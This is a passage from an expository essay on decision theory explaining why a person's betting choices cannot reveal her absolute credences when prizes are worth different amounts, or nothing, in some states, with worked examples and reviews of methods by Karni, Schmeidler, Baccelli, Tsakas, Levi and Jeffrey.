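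The second premise also requires that the choice of act not affect the probability of the state. Baccelli imagines an archer who is offered $100 if he misses a target. He can guarantee a win by missing on purpose, so accepting the offer reveals little about his aim. Likewise, if Lena could pay for a measure that would lower the probability of doom from 0.25 to 0.24, doom would contribute 0.25 × c to one act and 0.24 × c to the other, and these do not cancel. Her choice would then depend on the reduction of 0.01 multiplied by how much worse doom is than the alternatives. An observer could not work out from that product how bad she thinks doom is, or whether its probability started at 0.25 or 0.90. Baccelli distinguishes this problem from one that would arise even if the archer always tried his best. The archer might be such a bad loser that he would not care about any winnings if he missed,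 and his bets would then be misleading.

The fourth premise limits how far the conclusion extends. If we replace doom in Lena's list with a recession in which a dollar is worth as much to her as in the other two states, she will pay $45 for a ticket on growth, $30 for one on stagnation and $25 for one on recession. If her credence in recession were 0.90, she would pay $90 for that last ticket. Some bets, such as those that lapse in a recession, would still not reveal the difference. Each of these bets leaves out a state, but it does not follow that there is one state that every bet leaves out. Choices reveal absolute credences when prizes matter in every state and keep their value. However, as with the woman who needs taxis, choices alone cannot show that prizes keep their value.

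Whether an event satisfies the fourth premise also depends on which prizes the observer considers. Savage thought it easiest to imagine a person who was indifferent among all the prizes if their range was narrow. The election expert might have no use for money if Adler won but badly want a visa to leave the country, so a bet with visas as prizes would reveal something about Adler's chances. Human extinction is a harder case because nobody would be left to receive a prize, so only something enjoyed beforehand could matter. Schipper considers theories in which an act can yield, in each state, only results that are possible in that state. If a state has only one possible result, such a theory makes it null, whatever the person believes about it or wants.

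### Credences presuppose a list of states

Lena's credences in growth, stagnation and recession add up to 1 because the method assumes that one of the three will happen. If neither she nor the observer has thought of a fourth possibility, each credence is conditional on the list being complete. In this sense all elicited credences are conditional, including those for events in which money keeps its full value.

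Savage was aware of this. In his theory a person makes a single decision that provides for every contingency, but nobody can plan a whole life in such detail. He therefore recommended treating simple problems as if they were the whole world. He could give no rule for choosing these small worlds and suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses his two proverbs to describe the limits of his theory. You can always look before you leap in a small world, but in a large one you cannot cross some bridges until you come to them.

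In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) study what happens to a person's credences when the list of states gets longer. Each of their states specifies the consequence of every act. With two acts and two possible consequences there are four states, and discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. One of their examples is Columbus, who presumably considered that he might reach India, turn back or drown, but could not have considered that he might discover a new continent.

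Their theorem assumes that the person maximises expected utility both before and after the discovery, and that the discovery does not change how she ranks lotteries over familiar prizes. It also assumes that if two acts have the same results in all the new states, she ranks them as she did before. Karni and Vierø compare this last assumption to the sure-thing principle. From these assumptions they prove that the ratios between her old credences stay the same. In a later paper they extend their approach from expected utility to a more general model of choice.

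Suppose Lena's colleague Petra has never thought of doom and gives growth 0.6 and stagnation 0.4. When doom occurs to her, she gives it 0.25, and her other credences fall to 0.45 and 0.30. Her old credence in growth equals her new credence in growth conditional on growth or stagnation, 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6. The theorem does not predict the 0.25 she gives doom. Karni and Vierø do not regard this as a serious limitation, because standard Bayesian theory does not predict anyone's starting credences either, and an observer can infer Petra's new credences from her choices once she considers all three states.

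That reply works for a recession, because an observer who adds it to the list can offer Petra tickets on it and learn her credence in it from the price she would pay. The reply does not work for doom if Petra, like Lena, would not care about prizes in that state. She would pay $60 and $40 for the other two tickets both before and after doom occurred to her. Karni and Vierø follow Savage in treating every null state as one the person believes impossible, so their model would imply that Petra believes doom is impossible. The opposite error is also possible, because if the devastated husband decided that he would care about money as a widower after all, his bets would change just as if he had discovered that his wife might die.

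Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, deny that rational people must always preserve the old ratios. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after she told you she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to a warm friendship than before. A defender of Karni and Vierø could say that you first add the new possibility without changing the ratios, and then change them in response to evidence. Steele and Stefánsson consider the second step unmotivated, since nothing has happened except that you thought of the party.

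They accept that the rule may be right for the restricted cases in which Karni and Vierø prove it, where each new state excludes all the old ones. Doom excludes both growth and stagnation, so Petra's case may be one of these. But if she thinks of doom by realising how powerful a new technology could be, the same thought might make growth seem more likely relative to stagnation. Her new credence in growth given no doom would then differ from her old 0.6. The old figure would still have depended on the old list, but she could not derive her new credences from it by any simple calculation.

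An observer cannot simply infer the person's list of states from her choices, either. Schipper shows this with Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. It seems reasonable to prefer a bet on red to a bet on green, but also to prefer a bet on "green or blue" to a bet on "red or blue". No credences in the three colours can explain both preferences if the person maximises expected utility, because adding blue to both sides of the first comparison should not reverse it. Schipper supposes that the person slightly distrusts the experimenter and suspects that there is also a brown ball, which would pay out on the two bets she prefers. If she expects 30 balls of each listed colour and one brown one, the bets on red and green are worth about $34 and $33, and the bets on "green or blue" and "red or blue" are worth about $67 and $66,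 so both preferences maximise expected value. The observer would think her inconsistent only because his list of states left out the brown ball.

Steele and Stefánsson discuss a proposal to complete the list with a catch-all, a state described only as "none of the above". People could then give some credence to possibilities they have not thought of, and an observer could sell tickets on the catch-all. But the price would reflect only those unlisted possibilities in which the buyer would care about winning. Suppose Lena gives 0.42 to growth, 0.28 to stagnation and 0.30 to something else, including 0.25 to catastrophes that would make money worthless to her. She will pay less than $7 for a ticket that pays $100 if something else happens.

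## When a prize is worth more in one state than in another

Few events would make money worthless to a person, but many would make it worth somewhat more or less. Her choices can then mislead an observer about how likely she thinks such an event is, even if she still cares what she wins when it happens. For example, the woman who needs taxis when it rains had a credence of 0.25 in rain, but her ticket price implied 0.40. Whenever a person's choices fit expected utility, an observer can replace her credences with very different ones and keep the fit by adjusting her utilities.

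### Trading credence against value

Let P(s) be a person's credence in state s, and let u(x, s) be the utility of prize x in that state. Pick any positive number a(s) for each state, and describe the same person with new credences Q and new utilities w:

Q(s) = a(s) × P(s) / T

w(x, s) = u(x, s) / a(s)

Here T is the sum of a(s) × P(s) over all states. Dividing by it makes the new credences add up to 1. If an act f yields the prize f(s) in state s, its expected utility under the new description is

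sum of Q(s) × w(f(s), s) = sum of [a(s) × P(s) / T] × [u(f(s), s) / a(s)] = (1/T) × sum of P(s) × u(f(s), s)

The factor a(s) cancels in every state. The new expected utility of each act is therefore its old expected utility divided by T, a positive number that is the same for every act. Both descriptions rank all acts in the same order, so no choice between acts can show which description is true.

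The observer can replace the old credences P with any new credences Q by setting a(s) = Q(s) / P(s), provided P and Q each give every state some chance. Baccelli points out that if the list of states is finite, the observer could even attribute equal credences in all the states to everyone who satisfies Savage's postulates. The observer could then explain any differences in their choices by differences in their utilities.

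Ines gives Adler, Brandt and Costa credences of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30 and values a dollar equally whoever wins. Vera is a voter with Marta's credences of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. A dollar is worth one seventh as much to Vera as to Ines if Adler wins, and three times as much if he loses.

| | Ines: credence × value of a dollar | Vera: credence × value of a dollar | Price of a $100 ticket, both women |
|---|---|---|---|
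| Adler wins | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.70 × 1/7 = 0.10 | $10 |
| Brandt wins | 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 | 0.20 × 3 = 0.60 | $60 |
| Costa wins | 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 | $30 |

The prices depend only on the products, which are the same for Vera and Ines. So they would accept and refuse exactly the same bets, even though Vera expects Adler to win and Ines does not.

How good or bad a state is overall does not affect the credences inferred from choices. As Tsakas notes, adding a constant to the utility of every prize in a state leaves them unchanged. The woman with the taxi fares dislikes rain, but that does not affect what she would pay for a ticket. A voter could dread Adler's victory and still reveal her true credence in it, if $100 would improve her life as much under him as under anyone else.

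### Revealed odds

For small bets, a simple formula gives the size of the error. Suppose an extra dollar adds m(A) to a person's utility in state A and m(B) in state B. A bet wins her g dollars in A and loses her h dollars in B, and both sums are small enough that m(A) and m(B) stay the same whether she wins or loses. Taking the bet changes her expected utility by

P(A) × m(A) × g − P(B) × m(B) × h

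She is indifferent when this is zero, which means that

h / g = [P(A) / P(B)] × [m(A) / m(B)]

An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same in both states will read h / g as her odds on A. So

revealed odds = true odds × ratio of the marginal values of the prize

If money has linear value within each state, the formula holds for bets of any size.

Tsakas applies the same reasoning to a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying a policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. The policy leaves her $90,000 better off if he stays paralysed and $10,000 worse off if he recovers, so her revealed odds on paralysis are 1 to 9, a credence of 0.10. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he is well because they can enjoy it together, her true odds are 2 to 9 and her credence is 0.18. If the costs of nursing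 make a dollar worth twice as much when he is paralysed, her true odds are 1 to 18 and her credence is 0.05.

Paying her for an accurate forecast would not help. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a forecaster receives a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of her error. Tsakas shows that even if the value she places on money is linear within each state, the odds she reports equal her true odds multiplied by the same ratio. She therefore shifts her forecast towards the state where a penalty would hurt her more.

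Baccelli also describes a milder case than the devastated husband. This man too has a credence of one half that his wife will die, but he would be downhearted if she did. He would carry on with his life but enjoy everything half as much. A dollar would then be worth half as much to him, so his choices reveal odds of 1 to 2 on her death instead of his true odds of 1 to 1, and the observer infers a credence of one third. The downhearted husband satisfies all of Savage's postulates, since he prefers more money in either state and his attitude to risk is the same in both.

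If we make money worth less and less to him as a widower, the revealed credence keeps falling.

| Value of a dollar if she dies, relative to its value if she lives | Revealed credence in her death if his true credence is 0.50 | Revealed credence if his true credence is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 1/10 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 1/100 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the devastated husband, for whom his wife's death is a null event. In every other row, an observer who somehow learned the ratio could divide it out of the revealed odds and recover the true credence. In practice, this is already difficult in the rows just above the last. When a dollar is worth a hundredth as much, a true credence of 0.50 supports a price of only about $1 for a $100 ticket, so a little carelessness about small sums could obscure the credence.

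Some differences in value show up in a person's choices. For the husband who would become more cautious if his wife died, x dollars have a utility of x if she lives and √x if she dies. His credence that she will die is one half. Suppose he can stake a prize either on her death or on an event that has a probability of one tenth and can happen only if she lives. With a prize of $100, the first bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the second 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the second. With a prize of $9, the figures are 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers the first. An observer cannot infer a consistent order of likelihood from these choices, and will realise that something is wrong. The downhearted husband's choices don't reveal the problem, because the ratio between the two values of a dollar is the same for every sum.

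### Dollars and yen

The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld published an example based on exchange rates in 1990. In its three states, a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen on the day that bets pay out. The agent can change money at that rate without a fee. She is indifferent between three tickets that pay the same number of dollars, each in a different state. An observer who assumes that a dollar has the same value in every state infers that she gives each state a credence of 1/3.

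A second observer runs the same experiment in yen. His tickets pay 15,000 yen, which the agent can exchange for $150, $120 or $100, depending on the state.

| Yen to the dollar | Credence inferred from dollar bets | Dollar value of 15,000 yen | Yen she would pay for the ticket | Credence inferred from yen bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/3 | $150 | 6,081 | 0.4054 |
| 125 | 1/3 | $120 | 4,865 | 0.3243 |
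| 150 | 1/3 | $100 | 4,054 | 0.2703 |

The agent is coherent in both currencies, and both observers have calculated correctly. But each assumes that his own currency is worth the same to her whatever the exchange rate, and they cannot both be right. If she buys everything in dollars at stable prices, the first observer's figures are plausibly her credences. If she lives in Osaka and shops in yen, the second observer's figures plausibly are. Then she thinks a rate of 150 less likely than a rate of 100, but a dollar is worth more to her at 150, and these effects cancel, so she is indifferent between the dollar tickets. If she spends some of her money in each country, both observers may be wrong.

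An observer who offered both currencies could discover part of this. At a rate of 100 the agent prefers 110 yen to a dollar, and at the other two rates she prefers the dollar. So at least one of the currencies changes in value from state to state, but the observer cannot tell which from her choices. Baccelli quotes Seidenfeld and his co-authors as calling the assumption of a constant value "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts".

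### Credences within a cell

The error in the revealed odds comes entirely from the ratio of marginal values, so the odds between two states are correct when a prize is worth the same in both. Suppose we can sort the states into cells so that the value of a dollar is constant within each cell, even if it differs between cells. As long as the prizes are worth something in a given cell, the observer can then infer the true odds between any two states in it, and therefore every credence conditional on that cell.

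Suppose the downhearted husband divides his credence of 0.50 in his wife's death into 0.30 for an infection and 0.20 for bleeding. From his bets, the observer infers 0.20 and 0.13. Both figures are a third too low, but their ratio is still 3 to 2, so the observer correctly infers a credence of 0.60 in infection given that she dies. The observer could not infer this conditional credence for the devastated husband, whose bets would imply 0 for both causes, as Lena's do for nuclear war and an asteroid.

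Tsakas relies on cells of this kind. Suppose the paralysed man is in a trial of a new drug. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care whether he was given the drug or a placebo, and money is worth the same to her whichever he was given. Her bets can therefore reveal her credence that he received the drug, given that he recovers. To derive her absolute credence in his recovery, Tsakas needs further assumptions about the trial.

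Choices cannot confirm that money has the same value in every state within a cell, just as they cannot confirm that it has the same value in all states. The observer has to judge this from what he knows about the person. But it is much easier to believe that a widower would value money equally whichever complication had killed his wife than that he would value it as much as before she died. This weaker assumption gives a weaker result, because it does not let the observer compare a state in one cell with a state in another.

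### Redescription, simplicity and risk aversion

Aumann raised the case of the sick wife in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze printed with Savage's reply in 1987. Savage answered that the prizes needed a fuller description. On his view, the husband is choosing between outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has failed", not between sums of money, and each of these outcomes can have a single fixed value.

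This reply has the same problem as the example of hot chocolate on a cold evening, because nobody can offer "$50 and the operation has failed" as a prize if the operation succeeds. Baccelli also objects that redescribing prizes would explain away every conceivable case of state-dependent utility. Savage put forward his third and fourth postulates as conditions that a person's preferences might fail to meet, but if prizes were described this way, no preferences could count as violating them.

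Another reply is to choose the simplest description that fits, where each prize has the same utility in every state. As with the election expert, this does no harm if we only want to predict bets. But Tsakas points out that we might also want to predict whether the paralysed man's wife will book a holiday for next summer, which depends on how likely she really thinks he is to recover. Baccelli objects that simplicity is a good reason to keep an assumption that is central to a theory but fits the evidence imperfectly, whereas here the competing descriptions fit the evidence equally well. A constant value for money is also not central to economics, since insurance economists routinely let it depend on a person's health. Simplicity also doesn't settle the credences of the agent with dollars and yen, because bets in either currency have a description that is simple in this sense, and the two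 descriptions give her different credences.

A more practical suggestion is to measure the person's risk aversion and correct for it. This can work when a difference in wealth causes the error. Suppose the utility of the farmer who would lose his crop in a drought is the square root of his wealth, which will be $10,000 after a drought and $40,000 otherwise. An extra dollar is then worth twice as much to him after a drought. If his credence in a drought is 0.20, his true odds are 1 to 4, but his revealed odds on small bets are 1 to 2, which implies a credence of 0.33. An observer who knew his wealth in each case and his attitude to risk could calculate the ratio of 2 and recover the credence of 0.20.

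The same correction would not help with the downhearted husband, who is risk-neutral whether his wife lives or dies. The observer would find nothing to correct and would still infer one third. Economists usually measure risk aversion by the Arrow–Pratt index, −u″(x) / u′(x), which is the proportional rate at which the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. Halving all the utilities in a state halves both derivatives and leaves the index unchanged, and Baccelli notes that the same is true of every rescaling. Choices can therefore reveal how a person ranks prizes and how she feels about risk within each state that matters to her, but they leave her credences in those states almost entirely undetermined.

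The binarized scoring rule, which pays him in chances to win a fixed prize, also fails, because the prize would still be worth half as much to him if his wife died. Tsakas therefore includes it among the methods that depend on prizes being worth the same in every state.

### Stakes and hedges in the laboratory

We can't check how large these errors are for a grieving husband, because nobody has an independent record of what he believes. Experimenters who create the stake themselves can compare people who have it with people who don't. In *Eliciting beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2013) used theory and experiment to study beliefs reported under a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest reporting by anyone who maximises her expected payment. They examined the effects of increasing the payments, giving the forecaster a financial stake in the event, and letting her take a further action to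 hedge her forecast. They found complex distortions in the reported beliefs.

Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, tested whether people hedge with the beliefs they state. Their experiment had nine versions and 282 participants in total. In one pair of versions, with 30 people in each, participants played a two-player game in which the first player can play safe or cooperate. If she plays safe, both players get 10 units. If both cooperate, they get 14 each. If only she cooperates, she gets 7 and the second player gets 17. Participants first decided what they would do as the second player, then guessed how many of the nine others in the room had chosen to cooperate in that role, and finally chose as the first player.

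The guess earned up to 15 units under a quadratic rule. A cautious person who meant to cooperate could therefore insure herself with a pessimistic guess, which would pay well if the others turned out to be selfish. This insurance cost little, because a guess that was off by three people still earned 13.3 units. One group was paid for both the guess and the game. For the other group, a random draw decided which one counted, so a good result in one could not make up for a bad result in the other.

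If people were hedging, the first group should have cooperated more often as first players, or made more pessimistic guesses when they cooperated. Blanco and colleagues found neither. In a 2008 version of the paper, they concluded that hedging was not a serious concern in experiments of this kind. By 2010 they were more cautious, warning that the opportunity to hedge had been hard to spot and the incentive to use it had been small. With 30 people in each group, the comparison could also have missed a modest effect.

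They therefore added a simpler game in which hedging was easier to notice. Two players each choose A or B, and each earns x if they choose the same letter. Each also earns x for correctly guessing the other's choice. A player who chooses A and guesses B is certain to earn x, while a player who chooses A and guesses A earns either 2x or nothing. If her utility is the square root of her earnings, she will prefer the certain x unless her credence that the other player will choose A is above 0.71. If she is 70 per cent confident of A, she will therefore guess B, and an observer who took her guess at face value would wrongly think she expected B.

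This time Blanco and colleagues found substantial evidence of hedging. A sizable share of players stated beliefs that conflicted with their own choices, and many explained the reasoning in a questionnaire afterwards. Some noticed the chance to hedge but preferred to take the risk. Others expected their partners to hedge and chose their own moves accordingly, so the opportunity affected even players who did not use it.

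Paying for only one of the two tasks reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. Some participants were confused, and a few liked knowing that they would be right in exactly one task, which gave them a known 50 per cent chance of payment instead of an uncertain one. The random draw is still a sound remedy in principle for a stake the experimenter has created, because he can decide that the game will not count, but he has no such control over the downhearted husband's stake in the operation.

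## Methods for recovering the absolute credence

Ordinary bets alone cannot separate the downhearted husband's credence in his wife's death from what money would be worth to him as a widower. An observer can look for evidence of how the value of a prize changes from state to state and divide that change out of the revealed odds, or can try to measure the credence without using a prize whose value might change.

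### Lotteries over states and prizes

In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler (1980) use a person's preferences among bets together with her preferences among lotteries whose outcomes combine a prize with a state, such as "a wet day and $100". Each lottery fixes the chance of rain, so her own credence in rain doesn't affect how she ranks the lotteries.

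Baccelli divides the method into three steps, which we can apply to the woman who needs taxis. Her credence in rain is 0.25, but her bets imply 0.40.

1. The observer infers from her bets that her revealed odds on rain are 2 to 3.
2. He asks her about the lotteries. She is indifferent between a wet day with $100 and a dry day with $100. She is also indifferent between a dry day with nothing and an even chance of a wet day with $100 or a wet day with nothing. The second answer puts a dry day with nothing halfway in value between the two wet days, and the first puts a dry day with $100 level with the better of them. So $100 is worth twice as much to her on a wet day as on a dry one.
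3. He divides the revealed odds by 2, which gives true odds of 1 to 3 and a credence of 0.25.

Each of Karni and Schmeidler's lotteries is possible in itself, unlike some of the acts that Savage's redescribed prizes would require. But nobody could ever choose between a lottery that guarantees rain and one that guarantees sunshine, so Baccelli describes the method as relying on impossible choices instead of impossible options. Philosophers dispute whether answers to questions about such choices are evidence of belief.

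The steps can be combined only if the woman has the same tastes in both rankings. Karni and Schmeidler assume that in any state that is not null, her preferences among prizes are the same whether a real bet or a hypothetical lottery offers them. If she would rather have $40 on a wet day than an even chance of $100, both rankings must reflect this. An observer can check whether they do, but he can't check the factor of 2 in a similar way. A wrong factor would give him a wrong credence, and the two together would still fit all her bets.

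In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) proposed a less demanding version. The person imagines that the states have particular probabilities, and the preferences among bets that she has under this supposition must be consistent with her actual preferences. If the woman supposes that rain has a probability of one half, she will be indifferent between $100 if it rains and $200 if it does not, which again implies a factor of 2. But if she still expects a dry day and reasons as if the probability were 0.40, she will be indifferent between $100 if it rains and about $133 if it does not. The observer, taking the probability to be one half, will infer a factor of 1.33 and a credence of 0.33, and he will not be able to detect the error from her answers.

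In *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, Karni and Mongin (2000) conclude that this version does not guarantee a unique probability, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of the probabilities the person is to imagine. Karni and Schmeidler's version does guarantee one, and it also uses comparisons between lotteries that give rain different chances. Someone who distorted those chances as the woman did would violate expected utility in some of these comparisons.

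According to Tsakas, Schervish and his co-authors also allow comparisons of lotteries in different states. Such comparisons would settle their puzzle about dollars and yen. The agent could report whether she would rather have a dollar when it buys 150 yen or when it buys 100, and the observer would learn which currency, if either, keeps its value for her.

They help less with Lena's credence in doom. If she is indifferent between "doom and $100" and "doom and nothing", the observer learns that she refuses to bet on doom because money would be useless to her then. Someone who thought doom impossible, but would welcome money if doom came, would prefer "doom and $100". Baccelli uses this test to tell conatively null events from cognitively null ones. But the observer still can't calculate Lena's credence, because in step 3 he would have to divide the weight she gives to prizes under doom by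 their value to her under doom, and both are zero. Any credence below 1 fits both rankings. Karni and Schmeidler likewise claim, in their 2016 note of the same title, that the probability is unique only when conditioned on a set of states.

### When the person can influence the state

The archer who can miss on purpose shows how influence over an outcome spoils a measurement of credence. Suppose he hits the target with probability 0.80 if he tries to hit it and 0.10 if he tries to miss. His credence in a hit then depends on which he tries to do, and a bet on hitting gives him a reason to shoot differently than a bet on missing does, so no single credence applies to every bet.

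Drèze saw that choices can also reveal this influence. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the archer wins $100 for a hit or for a miss. If he learns the result only after shooting, he has an even chance of winning however he shoots, so the offer is worth $50 to him. If he learns it before shooting, he wins with probability 0.80 after heads and 0.90 after tails, so the offer is worth $85. An archer with no influence over his arrow would not pay to learn the result early.

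Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof that influence can prevent an observer from trading credence against value. Suppose the archer's credence in a hit is 0.80 when he bets on hitting, and the observer tries to describe it as 0.40. The observer must then multiply the credence in a hit by 1/2 and the credence in a miss by 3, which gives 0.40 and 0.60, and adjust the value of a dollar in the opposite direction. This works for bets on hitting. But if the value of a dollar depends only on whether the arrow hits, the same two factors must apply when the archer bets on missing. His credences of 0.10 and 0.90 then become 0.05 and 2.70, which sum to 2.75. Dividing both by 2.75 would make them sum to 1, but it would also shrink the expected utility of bets on missing relative to bets on hitting, so the description would no longer fit his choices. Both factors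 must equal 1 to work for both kinds of bet.

With more states, the person needs more ways to influence them. Baccelli's condition is that there must be as many linearly independent lists of credences as there are states, so that no list is a weighted combination of the others. One of his examples has three states and three lists:

- 1/6, 1/3, 1/2
- 1/8, 1/2, 3/8
- 1/12, 2/3, 1/4

The second list is the average of the other two, so it adds no information. If the first credence in every list is doubled and the third credence is reduced by one third, each list still sums to 1, so the observer cannot rule out the alternative.

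Baccelli also has to assume that exerting influence does not itself make the person worse off, and that the value of a prize can vary with the state but not with the act. He presents the second assumption as weaker than Savage's but of the same kind, since choices do not confirm it either.

Drèze drew the paradoxical conclusion that a subjective probability is precisely definable "only when that probability is chosen by the decision-maker". Baccelli disagrees, because a similar result holds for people who use the maxmin rule. Even if they can't influence the state, the probabilities that give the lowest value differ from act to act. Under his assumptions, their choices can reveal the whole set of probabilities, but he warns that this set may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as belief. The problem remains unsolved for people who maximise expected utility and can't influence the state,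 such as Mr Smith in the hospital waiting room.

The proof covers only cases without null states, and Baccelli notes that the solutions he examines make no significant progress on null events. Influence of a known size can do better. Suppose Lena could buy a device that would stop doom, if doom were coming, with a known probability r. She would pay with money that is useless to her under doom. Let W be the difference in value between a future without doom and one with it, measured in dollars. The highest price k that she would pay then satisfies

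(0.75 + 0.25 × r) × k = 0.25 × r × W

The left side is the expected cost, which she feels only if there is no doom or the device stops it. The right side is the expected benefit. She would pay 0.25 × W for a device that always works and about 0.143 × W for one that works half the time, so she would pay 1.75 times as much for the better device. The unknown W cancels out of this ratio, which in general equals 2 minus her credence in doom. Someone with a credence of 0.90 would pay only 1.1 times as much for the better device, because she thinks she is unlikely to need the money unless the device works, and so would pay a very high price even for the worse one.

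So choices could reveal an absolute credence in doom even though no prize matters under doom. The calculation assumes that money has linear value over very large sums, and that a dollar is worth as much in a rescued world as in one that was never in danger. It also requires large reductions in risk. If the two devices worked with probabilities of 1 and 2 per cent, Lena would pay 1.99 times as much for the better one, while someone who thought doom very unlikely would pay almost exactly twice as much. A hospital might offer the devastated husband a better surgeon, but nobody can sell Lena a device that reliably prevents human extinction, so her preferences would again be hypothetical.

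### Credences about one's own acts

Bets on a state that the archer can influence reveal his credence in a hit given that he tries to hit, and given that he tries to miss. These conditional credences determine an absolute credence only if he also has credences about what he will try to do. If his conditional credences are 0.80 and 0.10, and he gives 0.6 to trying to hit, his absolute credence in a hit is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.52. The philosopher Isaac Levi denies that someone who is still deciding what to do should have credences about what he will choose.

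*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) starts from a bet. Suppose Lena is choosing between shares and bonds, prefers shares, and is offered a ticket that pays $100 if she buys shares. She can buy the ticket and the shares together, so she gains at any price below $100. If her credence equals her betting rate, she must be certain that she will buy shares. But Levi holds that people can deliberate only about options they regard as serious possibilities. If Lena is certain that she won't buy bonds, bonds are no longer an option for her, and a theory of rational choice has nothing left to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she should assign any credence to buying shares while she deliberates.

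Wlodek Rabinowicz replies to Levi that Lena's willingness to buy the ticket together with the shares does not settle what she would pay for the ticket on its own. If she has any doubt that she will buy the shares, she may be wary of paying almost $100 for the ticket. Levi answers that someone who doubts this does not fully control the purchase, and that a person who treats the purchase as outside her control is predicting rather than deliberating, in which case he does not object to her having credences about her acts. He concedes that a deliberating agent could also have such credences without contradiction, but considers them a "useless epiphenomenon" because she does not need them to compare her options.

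The price of $100 reflects Lena's control over the purchase, just as the archer's bet on a miss reflects his control over the arrow. This makes the bet a poor measure of her credence, but it doesn't settle whether she has one. Even if Levi is right, his thesis applies only to absolute credences in states that the person can influence, and only while she deliberates. Lena cannot influence doom, so the thesis gives no reason to doubt that she has an absolute credence in it.

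### Ranking pieces of news

Levi's thesis would rule out Jeffrey's theory as a theory of decision, as Levi points out, because Jeffrey assigns a probability to every proposition, including those about the agent's own acts. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Jeffrey gave up the division into acts, states and prizes. We can think of a person in his theory as ranking propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. The desirability V of "A or B", where A and B cannot both be true, is an average weighted by credence:

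V(A or B) = [P(A) × V(A) + P(B) × V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

This seems promising for doom, because how bad the news "growth or doom" would be for Lena depends on how likely she thinks doom is, regardless of whether she would want money if doom came.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for theories of this kind, and it does not give a unique probability. Let the news of something already certain have desirability 0. Then for any number c that keeps 1 + c × V(A) positive for every proposition A, the observer can replace P and V with

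P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + c × V(A))

V′(A) = V(A) / (1 + c × V(A))

The product of credence and desirability is the same as before, so the averaging rule still holds. The new credences still add up to 1. V′ is higher whenever V is higher, so the ranking does not change. Suppose for simplicity that Lena assigns desirability 20 to growth, 10 to stagnation and −48 to doom, regardless of how each comes about.

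| | Lena's credence | Credence if c = 0.01 | Credence if c = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Stagnation | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Doom | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

All three columns fit the same ranking of every proposition. Other values of c can give doom any credence strictly between 0 and 0.85.

There are two ways to narrow down Lena's credences. If her desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, any c other than 0 would make 1 + c × V(A) negative for some proposition A, so her credences are unique. The second way uses her bets. Her prices of $60 and $40 imply that she thinks growth is 1.5 times as likely as stagnation, and among the descriptions that fit her ranking of news, only her real credences have this ratio. Her bets and ranking together therefore show that her credence in doom is 0.25, which neither shows alone. This method assumes that a dollar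 is worth the same to her under growth as under stagnation. It also depends on comparisons that are not choices, since nobody can offer Lena a choice between making "growth or doom" true and making "stagnation" true.

### A proxy without stakes of its own

Tsakas tries to avoid hypothetical preferences by asking about a second fact, which he calls a proxy. In the drug trial, the paralysed man's wife knows that he has a 50 per cent chance of receiving the drug instead of a placebo. The observer asks her for two conditional credences:

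- that he received the drug, given that he recovers: 0.80
- that he received the drug, given that he remains paralysed: 0.40

A scoring rule pays her for the first answer only if he recovers and for the second only if he does not, so a difference in the value of money between the two states affects neither answer. Let r be her credence that he will recover now that he is in the trial. The two answers must average out to her overall credence that he received the drug:

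0.80 × r + 0.40 × (1 − r) = 0.50

So r = 0.25, and the observer can fill in her credences in all four combinations.

| | Recovers | Remains paralysed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Tsakas wants the credence she would have had without the trial. He takes this to be her credence in recovery given the placebo, which is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10. The observer can now also work out what money is worth to her. Her indifference about the insurance policy implied a credence of 0.90 in his recovery, so a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

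The method assumes that the proxy, the husband's having received the drug, has an objective probability and that the wife's actual credence in it exactly equals that probability. The observer can't check this by selling her tickets on the drug. Recovery is more likely if he had it, and a dollar's value to her depends on whether he recovers, so her price would be distorted. Suppose the assumed probability is 0.50, but she privately suspects that the doctors favour her husband, and her credence that he received the drug is 0.60. Her two answers then imply that r is 0.50 and her credence without the trial is 0.25, but the observer would calculate 0.25 and 0.10. The error in r is the error in the assumed probability divided by the difference between her two answers. If her answers had been 0.52 and 0.48, an error of only 0.01 in the assumed probability would have moved r by 0.25.

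Tsakas's method requires three further conditions. First, once the wife knows whether her husband recovered, she must not care which treatment he had, so the drug must have no side effects that would matter to her. Second, the placebo must not change his chance of recovery. Third, her two answers must differ, because if both were 0.50, every value of r would satisfy the equation. The observer can test only the third condition, and only if he assumes the first.

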